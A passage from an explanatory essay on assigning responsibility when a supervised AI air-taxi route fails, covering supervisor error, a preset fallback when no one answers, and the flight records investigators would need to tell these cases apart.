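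Suppose the supervisor approves a route that crosses a no-fly zone. If the screen clearly showed the crossing and there was time to look, the supervisor made a mistake, and the operator should be responsible for the training and procedures behind it. If the map lacked the zone, whoever supplied the map or failed to update it should bear most of the responsibility. If the operator had given one person twelve aircraft and a five-minute queue, it should not be able to blame that person for a hurried decision.

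Suppose nobody answers the request, the aircraft turns for A, and A's pad is blocked. Engineers had already written the deadline rule and a manager had already approved A as a fallback. Nobody made a new decision during the flight, so the operator and the designers should be responsible for the result. The supervisor's silence matters only if the request was visible and the supervisor was free to deal with it.

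An investigator needs good records to tell these cases apart. In its guidance, EASA already expects AI systems to record data for accident investigations. For the air taxi, the record should include the exact plan, the model version, the result of each check, the age of the data, the times of the request and the answer, and an image of what the supervisor saw. Without that image, an investigator could not tell whether the supervisor approved the plan carelessly or was misled by the screen.
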